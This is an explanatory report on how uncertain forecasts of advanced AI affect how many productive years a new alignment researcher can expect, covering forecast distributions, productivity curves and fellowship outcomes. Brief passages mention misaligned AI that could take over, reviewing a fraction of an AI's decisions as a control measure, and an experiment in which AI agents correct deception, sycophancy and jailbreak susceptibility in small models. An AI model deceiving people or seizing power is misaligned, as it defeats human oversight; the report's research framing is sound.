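# How many productive years a new AI alignment researcher can expect if advanced AI arrives soon

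## What a productive career year is and why AI timelines change the count

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Most newcomers need time to learn before they can contribute, and many expect that AI will become capable enough within their working lives to take over the work or make it too late to help. How long a person should train therefore depends partly on how much time is left, which nobody knows.

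A master's student in AI at the University of Amsterdam had planned to take a PhD in a safety-relevant area and then become a research scientist. In an online post, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, the student wrote that recent progress suggested an even chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. A PhD would take four or five of those years, while an engineering job needed far less preparation. The student asked how the value of an engineer in one year compared with the value of a researcher in five or six, and suspected that the answer might change once human-level AI was clearly approaching. More recent advice is more urgent. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez urges listeners to switch to AI safety now because 2027 might be the last year in which they can make a difference, though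 she allows that there may be more time.

### The work and the people who enter it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis mostly on behaviour. One meaning given in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) is that a system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, a standard that ordinary product improvement also serves. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* focuses more specifically on systems that aim at things people do not want and plan well enough to threaten humanity's influence over its own future. The choice of definition affects any count of productive years. A year spent making a chatbot follow instructions is productive if alignment means reliable task execution, but may add little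 if the aim is to keep a much more capable system from seizing power.

Most alignment research falls between experiment and theory. Experimenters test current models for dangerous behaviour, study their internal workings or look for ways to contain a model that might be unsafe. Theorists prove theorems and build formal frameworks for systems that do not exist yet. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in universities and in nonprofits. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 researchers were working on existential risks from AI in 2022.

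Most students and career changers entering alignment research have a quantitative background. A strong software engineer may be able to apply immediately for a job as a research contributor, who runs experiments that others have proposed. Research leads propose the projects and manage the team, and the vast majority of them have a PhD. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years.

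"Advanced AI" can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a slightly stronger definition, a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the term overloaded and recommends clarifying it at every use. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Because AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, the two could arrive years apart.

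### A career as output per year

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a given milestone. The single year people often quote as "their timeline" is a summary of that distribution. The count of productive years ends at the event after which a new researcher's work is assumed to lose most of its value. This end point might be when AI systems become better than people at alignment research, or when the decisions that research could have informed have been made.

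The productivity curve plots a researcher's useful output per year against time since entering the field. The training lag is the time between starting to prepare and doing useful work. A productive year is the amount of useful work a competent, established researcher does in a year. In the picture below, a full row of ten marks stands for one productive year.

```
Year 1
Year 2   ##
Year 3   ####
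Year 4   #######
Year 5   ##########
Year 6   ##########
- - - - - - - - - - - -  end point (date unknown)
Year 7   ..........
Year 8   ..........
```

This hypothetical entrant has a training lag of about a year and reaches full output in year five. Six calendar years yield 33 marks, or 3.3 productive years. If the end point had come after year three, the total would have been 0.6, and after year eight it would have been 5.3. The dotted rows show work the entrant would have done at full output if AI had come later. People who train longer usually start filling in marks later, in the hope of filling more each year, and an outstanding research lead might fill more than ten in a year. Whether longer training is worthwhile depends on where the dashed line falls.

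### Subtracting the training from the median

A researcher's career length can be estimated roughly by subtracting the date training ends from the median arrival date, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a deliberately simplified case in which someone is considering a master's in public policy. The degree would run from January 2027 to December 2028 and make each later year 40% more productive. The median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033. Starting work at once leaves seven productive years. Starting after the degree leaves five, which at 1.4 times the output are also worth seven. If the median were a year earlier, starting at once would be better, by 6 years' worth of output to 5.6, and if it were a year later, the degree would be better, by 8.4 to 8. A one-year shift in the median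 is therefore enough to change which plan is better, and no forecaster can place the median that precisely.

A five-year PhD does much worse in the same calculation. With a median of seven years, it leaves only two, so it would have to make each remaining year 3.5 times as productive to break even. The Amsterdam student, with a median of 15 years, would have had ten left after a five-year course and needed a factor of only 1.5.

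Versions of this reasoning have reached the general press. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* repeats what two young people told Forbes. Alice Blair left MIT because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated, and now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in the university's AI safety club, said that if automation will end a person's career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, answered that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. He disputes the date, so someone who accepted his view could still do the same subtraction and would find more years left.

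Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, makes the argument about doctorates in general. *A Ex-Google AI Pioneer Says Getting a Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence* (Shibu, 2025) reports his claim that AI's problems will be solved in the five to seven years that a PhD takes. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026) reports that he extends the point to doctors and lawyers. Tarifi attaches no probability to any of these claims. Jurković does make his argument conditional, and his conclusion follows from the condition, but a planner who drops the condition and treats the date as settled is making a mistake.

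### Why a median is not a deadline

In July 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a cancer with a median survival of eight months after discovery. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, Gould (1985) wrote that he suspected most people would make the same mistake and conclude that they would probably be dead in eight months. But half of all patients live longer than the median. The distribution also had to be lopsided, because the shorter survival times all fell between zero and eight months, while the longer ones could extend for years. Gould died in May 2002, almost twenty years after the diagnosis.

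AI arrival dates have the same shape because AI that has not arrived cannot arrive before today, but it may take decades. The comparison is limited because Gould's median came from recorded cases, while an AI timeline comes from judgement. Gould also had personal reasons to expect to outlive the median, including his youth and early diagnosis. A new researcher has no similar reason to expect more time than others, because AI arrives on the same date for everybody.

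An invented example shows what the subtraction leaves out. Suppose a student begins a five-year PhD today, and ten arrival dates for advanced AI, counted in years from now, are equally likely.

| Years until the end point | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left after the PhD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 30 |

The median is seven, with five dates before it and five after, so the subtraction gives the student two years, but none of the ten cases leaves exactly two. In three of them, the end point arrives during the doctorate and leaves no years, which someone planning on two has not prepared for. Half of the cases leave three years or more. The average number of years left is 6.8, more than three times the result of the subtraction, because an early arrival cannot reduce the remaining years below zero, while a late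 one can add many.

That average depends heavily on the two latest dates, which contribute 47 of the 68 years in the bottom row. Anyone who doubts those dates, or thinks work aimed at them matters less, should expect a much smaller figure. Using the whole distribution instead of the median also raises the figure for someone who skips the PhD, from seven years to 11.1, so it changes the comparison but doesn't settle it in favour of the degree.

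In *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a first-year university student weighed two scenarios, short and medium timelines, instead of relying on a single date. The student assumed that the two were equally likely, that rushing into technical research would produce 5 units of impact if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, and that staying in education and building foundations would produce 0 and 50. The expected impact is then 3.5 units for rushing into research and 25 for staying in education. Rushing is better only if the chance of short timelines exceeds about 91%.

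This improves on the subtraction because a plan that fails in one scenario still gets credit for the other. But the student says openly that the numbers are made up, and the result depends almost entirely on the 50. At even odds, the slow path wins with any figure above 7, which means several years of foundations would have to make someone more than three and a half times as useful as the sprinter in the medium case. The student assumed 25 times, and the calculation gives no evidence for either multiple.

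### What a better estimate needs

Each of the student's four payoffs combines several guesses. An entrant can do better by estimating four quantities separately: the arrival distribution, the productivity curve, the weight of each year and the chance of getting a post. The median subtraction also depends on all four, but it uses a convenient default for each.

A new researcher needs the full probability distribution of arrival dates for a clearly defined AI milestone, rather than the single date used by default. The most important part is the probability that the milestone arrives during training, because that is the chance that the training never leads to productive work.

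The default productivity curve has no output during training and full output from the day training ends. Few careers follow this pattern, because new employees take time to become useful and some students do useful research before they graduate. 80,000 Hours thinks most contributor roles in theoretical safety are probably in academia, and gives PhD students on relevant projects as its example. Students can also leave a doctorate before finishing it. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Fore that a student with no professional experience had recently left for a "high six-figure" job offer.

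By default, the third quantity gives equal weight to every year before the end point and none to any year after it. Levin objects to treating the arrival of transformative AI as such a deadline. He argues that some of the most important decisions have probably been made already, and that others will come shortly before or after the first AI that poses a serious risk of human extinction. If people survive that period, they will still have to decide what to do with the technology. He also expects one person's work to matter more if AI comes soon, while few others are working on the problem. On his view, the years after the end point, which the subtraction leaves out, still have value, and the early years, which a long course of training would use up, deserve extra weight.

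The subtraction assumes that the person gets a post, and so does a comparison between working as an engineer next year and as a researcher in five or six years. 80,000 Hours describes the roles as very hard to get, partly because the field is short of managers. Someone who applies now and gets only rejections for a year loses that year just as a student would, and may learn less. Doctoral applicants may also need time to qualify before the five years begin, since a place in a top-20 machine learning programme would probably require something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

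## Choosing the end point and the forecast

A new researcher has to choose an end point before using anyone else's forecast. It could be when AI can do the researcher's own job, when AI can do all AI research, or when AI transforms society.

### Three end points

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines an Automated Coder in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI so useful for programming that a company building AGI would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than go without it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

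The philosopher Toby Ord uses a later end point. He counts AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A critic objected that these could happen at quite different times, and that people would argue for years about whether any of them had. Ord replied that if planners used a more clearly defined event, such as AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, they would still have to forecast how that event relates to the deadline for solving alignment. He is right about planning, but his vague definition makes his forecast hard to score afterwards.

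These end points can be years apart because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated that the horizon was around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's own tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies. The horizons for these two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. A new researcher who writes code that automatic tests can check may face competition from AI long before one who decides which experiments are worth running.

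One forecaster may also expect a milestone sooner than another does, but expect a different milestone later. In a comment on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Greenblatt expected automated coding sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, but expected AI that outperforms top experts later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the later milestones will come close together. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that an AI able to take over AI research would soon build one that could do nearly everything else. Anyone who accepts this can use almost the same date for the automation of AI research and the transformation of society.

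A researcher's work may still have value after any of these points. Once AI can do an engineer's coding, the engineer may direct AI systems instead. The productivity curve includes the effect of automated alignment research on output. After AI can do all AI research, someone may still have to judge whether to trust the automated researchers. Alignment results are often harder to check than a score on a capability test, so AI could take over safety research later than other AI research. Levin pointed out that people may have decisions left to make even after society has changed. The work loses all its value only at what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

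The automation of AI research is probably the best main end point for a new researcher who hopes to work in or near an AI company, because that is when demand for human researchers would change most. Later years can still count at a reduced value.

### A plan with two phases

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, decided to act as if he had four years before AGI development had advanced enough that he should substantially change his work, and then three more before AI had transformed the world unrecognisably. He called these phases the midgame and the endgame.

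During the midgame, AI companies build systems they don't expect to be transformative, and alignment research is mostly practice for later. During the endgame, the companies believe they are about to build transformative models that could try to take over. Shlegeris thought researchers could not count on having time by then to invent fundamentally new techniques. He expected to stop doing open-ended research at an independent organisation and to work in or closely with an AI company on methods that were nearly ready to use.

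He had assumed most of his impact would come in the midgame, but became less sure as he worked through the plan. Someone who spent four years on one narrow problem might be the person a company needed in the endgame. His example of such a problem was deciding which 0.1% of an AI's decisions people should review if they could review no more than that. He planned to give about 70% of his effort to midgame work and 20% to learning things with no immediate benefit.

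Counted from 2023, his phases end in 2027 and 2030. He deliberately made the first phase shorter than his median estimate, which now looks wise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. That threshold comes close to Shlegeris's description of the endgame. His three-year estimate for the endgame looks less secure, because he set it at about the length he expected, with no margin. The endgame could be much shorter if Mowshowitz is right about how quickly AI would advance after automating AI research, or much longer on Ord's dates.

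### What forecasters expect

Published medians range from 2030 to 2047, partly because they are for different events. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is a leading proponent of short timelines, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects slower progress. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval and a 10% chance that it comes after.

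| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gave it in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to past 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
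| Erdil, as Ord gave it in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

The survey's date of 2047 was thirteen years earlier than the date the same team found in 2022, so it may well be out of date. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had also expected AI to start writing simple Python code in 2027, but it could do so by 2023. Ord notes that on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

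Ord thinks most people should hold a broad distribution like his. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The forecasters also have broad distributions. Kokotajlo thought AI was most likely to match top experts in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this distribution would conclude that it could happen next year or six presidential terms from now.

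Ord argues that a wide range of credible dates doesn't allow people to plan for whichever one they prefer. He compares someone who does so with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks people can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it may last until the events are under way. Greenblatt agrees that the range is wide but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, mainly because work has more leverage if AI arrives soon.

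### Turning percentages into a survival table

Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which gives a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Subtracting the running total from 100% gives survival probabilities of 72%, 37% and 24% at the ends of the three terms. Terms end in January, so these figures approximate the probabilities at the ends of 2028, 2032 and 2036.

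The simplest way to fill in the years between is to assume a constant hazard rate within each term. Survival falls from 72% to 37% over four years, so each year multiplies it by the fourth root of 37/72, which is about 0.85. The hazard rate is then about 15% a year, and the first step is:

```
Survival at end of 2029 = 72% × (37/72)^(1/4) = 61%
```

The same method gives a hazard rate of about 11% a year in the current term and 10% a year from 2033 to 2036. As a check, survival falls below 50% just after the end of 2030, close to Kokotajlo's stated median.

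Ord gave a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, about 20% within five and 50% by 2038. He and Kokotajlo forecast events that are not identical but are similar enough to combine the forecasts for a rough plan. To weight the two forecasts equally, the entrant averages their survival probabilities for each year.

Both forecasts date from March 2026, and AI of this kind had not arrived by that autumn. For an entrant who starts in January 2027, the last column therefore shows each mixed figure divided by 94%, the mixed probability that such AI would not arrive by the end of 2026.

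| End of year | Kokotajlo | Ord | Equal mix | Equal mix, if AI has not arrived by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 91% | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| 2027 | 81% | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| 2028 | 72% | 91% | 81% | 86% |
| 2029 | 61% | 86% | 73% | 78% |
| 2030 | 52% | 81% | 66% | 70% |
| 2031 | 44% | 76% | 60% | 64% |
| 2032 | 37% | 71% | 54% | 57% |
| 2033 | 33% | 67% | 50% | 53% |
| 2034 | 30% | 63% | 46% | 49% |
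| 2035 | 27% | 59% | 43% | 45% |
| 2036 | 24% | 55% | 40% | 42% |

Someone who began a five-year PhD in January 2027 would have a 64% chance of finishing before the end point. The entries in the last column for 2027 to 2036 add up to 6.4, the average number of complete years before the end point in that decade.

Mixing the two forecasts keeps the chances of early and late arrival, which a single date would hide. Averaging the two medians would have given 2034, almost the same midpoint as the mix, but that date alone would not show the 19% chance, in the mix as it stood in March, that AI arrives before the end of 2028. At the slow end, if a third of the weight went to a forecaster who gave AI no chance before 2037, the chance that AI has not yet arrived could not fall below 33% at any point in the table.

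Greenblatt's figures, treated the same way, give 91%, 81%, 71%, 61% and 52% for the end of each year from 2026 to 2030. These almost match Kokotajlo's column, but Greenblatt was forecasting the automation of AI research, which should come before the event Kokotajlo was forecasting. An entrant who compared the dates without the definitions would wrongly think that the two men agreed.

### The revisions of November 2026

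In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers still directed the work.

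A doubling in the pace of AI progress matters because it implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. She calls the estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence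 within a year.

Lifland and his co-authors estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A new researcher who saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027 would lower a 50% forecast to 35%.

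If the November forecast replaces Kokotajlo's column in the mix and Ord's stays the same, the chance of reaching the end of 2027 before the end point falls from 93% to between 66% and 81%. This large drop comes from one group's revision, and Ord gave his figures before METR's report came out.

### Why one year makes a poor plan

Not long before, the same forecasters had moved their estimates later. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 by November. He made the July change partly because the group had corrected its own model, not because of any change in AI. Greenblatt had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, but he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that it had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

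The trend reversed in the first quarter of 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Around then, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog noticed that Kokotajlo had lowered his probability of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Three months later, the group's probability range for nearly the same event was 35% to 65%.

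Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also brought his dates forward. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it would arrive in about 2030, and later that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029. He acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

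Suppose a student in November 2025 had treated Lifland's forecast of 2035 as a deadline. A PhD from late 2026 to late 2031 would have seemed to leave more than three years for work afterwards. A year later, Lifland expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, when the student would be barely a year into the PhD. Someone who leaves a degree in January 2027 because of the latest forecasts could make the opposite mistake, since Lifland's median moved four years later within seven months in 2025 and could do so again.

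Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes advanced AI will arrive after 2027, or if it depends on arrival in 2027 and has no fallback. The size of past forecast revisions gives a rough idea of how much change a plan has to withstand. A training route that still makes sense if the median forecast moves three years in either direction is safer than one that fits today's median exactly.

### The case for later dates

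The writer Ramez Naam disputes the evidence for very short timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. The length of the tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements implied.

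The end point depends heavily on whether the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing. Naam says that it widens every month, while Greenblatt, writing earlier in 2026, found a gap of only two to three times that didn't seem to be growing rapidly. Greenblatt estimates that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025. At that rate, a constant threefold gap would delay the end point by about seven months, which would make little difference to a career plan. A growing gap could delay it by years.

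Naam and METR also study different companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the kind he needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only Anthropic. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Naam's data do not refute METR's finding, however, because AI that fails at long, messy projects could still help the people running those projects work much faster.

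Recent experience gives some support to forecasters who expect faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, and only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. But a period of unusually fast progress makes anyone who tends to predict fast progress look accurate, and none of the forecasts he scored shows who is right about AGI.

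Mowshowitz expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Hassabis thinks AI still needs to learn continuously from experience, remember more reliably and reason more consistently before it counts as AGI. An entrant who finds the case for slower progress persuasive could give Ord's forecast three times the weight of the AI Futures Project's. With 50% as the midpoint of the group's range, the chance that the end point comes after 2027 would be about 85%. That leaves roughly a one-in-seven chance that a course begun in January will not have a full year to run.

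## Estimating how fast an entrant becomes useful

Two people who expect advanced AI on the same date can still expect to do very different amounts of useful work before then, because one may be helping a team within months while the other needs six years to reach full output. An entrant has to estimate their own productivity curve from little evidence.

### Three productivity curves

Research engineers, who run other people's experiments, tend to become useful soon after learning a team's tools if they are already strong programmers. Their contribution then levels off, because one person can run only so many experiments. Research leads take longer to become useful but eventually contribute more, because a good choice of project directs the work of a whole team. Most people need to see several projects succeed and fail before they choose well. Other researchers, theorists especially, produce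 most of their value in a few results. They may go years without an important result and then produce one that changes what the rest of the field works on.

The figures below are invented and express each curve in productive years. Those for the last kind of researcher are based on a 10% chance each year, starting in the second year, of a result worth ten productive years.

| Year | Engineer, that year | Engineer, total | Lead, that year | Lead, total | Few results, average total | Few results, chance of none yet |
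|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 66% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6 | 53% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 7 | 48% |

The lead eventually produces twice as much per year as the engineer but does not overtake the engineer's total until the eighth year. Under the equal mix of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts, someone who starts in January 2027 has a 49% chance of completing the eighth year before the end point. The researcher who depends on a few results has almost the same average total as the engineer, but has about an even chance of producing nothing in eight years. A funder with many such researchers can rely on the average, but a single researcher may lose funding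 long before the big result comes.

### Working out which curve applies

Studies of scientists' careers give limited guidance. Decades of research suggested that a typical scientist's yearly output of papers rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2017) found that only about a fifth of 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada clearly fitted this pattern. The average curve is therefore a poor guide to any one person's output, and the sample leaves out everyone who quit before becoming a professor.

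*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. If alignment works the same way, a researcher's chance of an important result depends mainly on how many projects they finish before the end point, and waiting to become senior before attempting anything ambitious wastes attempts. A lead's advantage may come from running more projects at once rather than better ones. However, citations are only a rough measure of scientific value, and an even rougher measure of whether work makes AI safer.

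An entrant's own record is better evidence. Someone who finishes well-specified experiments quickly, and whose code other people keep using, has reason to expect the engineer's curve. Signs of a future lead include accurately predicting which experiments will work and having collaborators take up one's project ideas. It is hard to predict who will produce a rare, important result, but having solved problems that others had given up on is some evidence. A research project of a few months can test all of this, though the results may be inconclusive. In 2024 MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, surveyed 16 people finishing its extension programme, and most were unsure of their direction, including whether to become engineers or scientists.

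Prior experience also affects how soon an entrant becomes useful. In an online discussion of career plans, one commenter argued that people overestimate how long it takes to contribute. The commenter wrote that a few people had done useful work within their first year, and that several respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience. The commenter conceded that those who contributed in their first year generally had a background in machine learning or AI. People with that background had done part of their training before they entered the field.

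Marius Hobbhahn already had a PhD in machine learning when he took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, and he now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research. Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023, wrote a paper that won an award at a major conference in 2024, and went on to work at Anthropic and mentor several later cohorts. Both careers appear in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, a page meant to attract applicants, so they show what is possible but may not be typical.

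### The training lag in fellowship data

Most published evidence on how long new researchers take to become useful comes from programmes that prepare people for safety work. ARENA runs a five-week course on the machine learning skills used in safety research. MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor for 12 weeks of research, and most fellows can then continue for another 6 to 12 months. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, fellows spend four months on projects that the company's researchers propose.

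| Programme and period | People | Prior experience | Publications | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 finished | 12 had or were studying for a PhD; 8 came from safety work or fellowships | No figure | 6 had full-time safety jobs lined up |
| MATS extension, April–July 2024 | 36, of whom 18 answered a later survey | 10-week main programme | About 75% published in some form, including blog posts and code | 61% full-time in safety, 17% without work |
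| MATS, late 2021 to September 2026 | 631 | Varied | Over 220 papers | 75% of alumni in the field |
| Anthropic fellows, early 2025 to late 2026 | Over 200 | No PhD or machine learning experience required | Over 65% of fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

The job figure for ARENA is almost no evidence of the course's effect, because all six people had their offers before it began. Two others entered a hiring process as a direct result of attending. Participants rated their skill at evaluating language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, and estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. By that estimate, the course saved them about a month. One participant thought the greater benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

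The survey of the 2024 extension took place nearly a year after its participants started the main programme. By then three in five were working on safety full-time, though many of them were independent researchers. MATS found no clear case of someone who had aimed for a job at a leading AI company and got one. Scholars said ten weeks had been long enough to build momentum but not to produce publishable results. The programme's report describes the 57% with peer-reviewed papers both as a share of those who published anything and as a share of the whole group, so the true share of the whole group could be as low as 43%.

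A later survey of MATS alumni helps show when first papers appear. Of the 33 respondents whose latest cohort was the eighth or its extension, 36% had published by the third quarter of 2025, compared with 73% of the 30 whose latest cohort was the seventh. The newer group's rate was probably lower because they had had less time. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more willing to, so both percentages may be too high.

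Anthropic used to report that over 80% of its fellows produced papers. The newer figure of 65% covers a larger and more recent group, some of whom may still be writing, and "published" may be a stricter test than "produced". Fellows now have four months, but when Anthropic announced the programme in 2024, it gave them six and hoped that each would be first or joint first author of a paper.

Estimates of how many alumni stay in the field are also uncertain. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* puts the share at about 80%, based on 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, but describes the result as directional. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship, so the estimate may be too high. In the extreme case where none of the missing alumni stayed, the true share would be only 27% to 40%. About 11%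 of the sample took another fellowship afterwards, which suggests that one programme often isn't enough training.

None of these programmes compares its participants with similar people who did not attend, so the data cannot show how much a fellowship shortens the training lag. ARENA had 571 applicants and 26 eventual finishers, and many of those it chose might have entered safety work without it. Someone who resembles the people admitted could reasonably expect a first paper roughly four to twelve months after starting full-time research. Taking the ARENA course, a MATS fellowship and its extension back to back would last 10 to 16 months. Someone who first has to learn programming or machine learning would need additional time. For most people, output at the time of a first paper is still well below its full level.

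### What AI agents can already do in alignment research

All of these estimates describe people who trained before AI could do much of the research. AI's ability to do research is improving fastest where researchers can score the results automatically.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Chen was an Anthropic fellow. The agents tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained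 the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could read each other's results before trying again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfection a method had closed:

```
share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)
```

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On a further test that the agents never saw, the best-scoring methods improved on the untrained model for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

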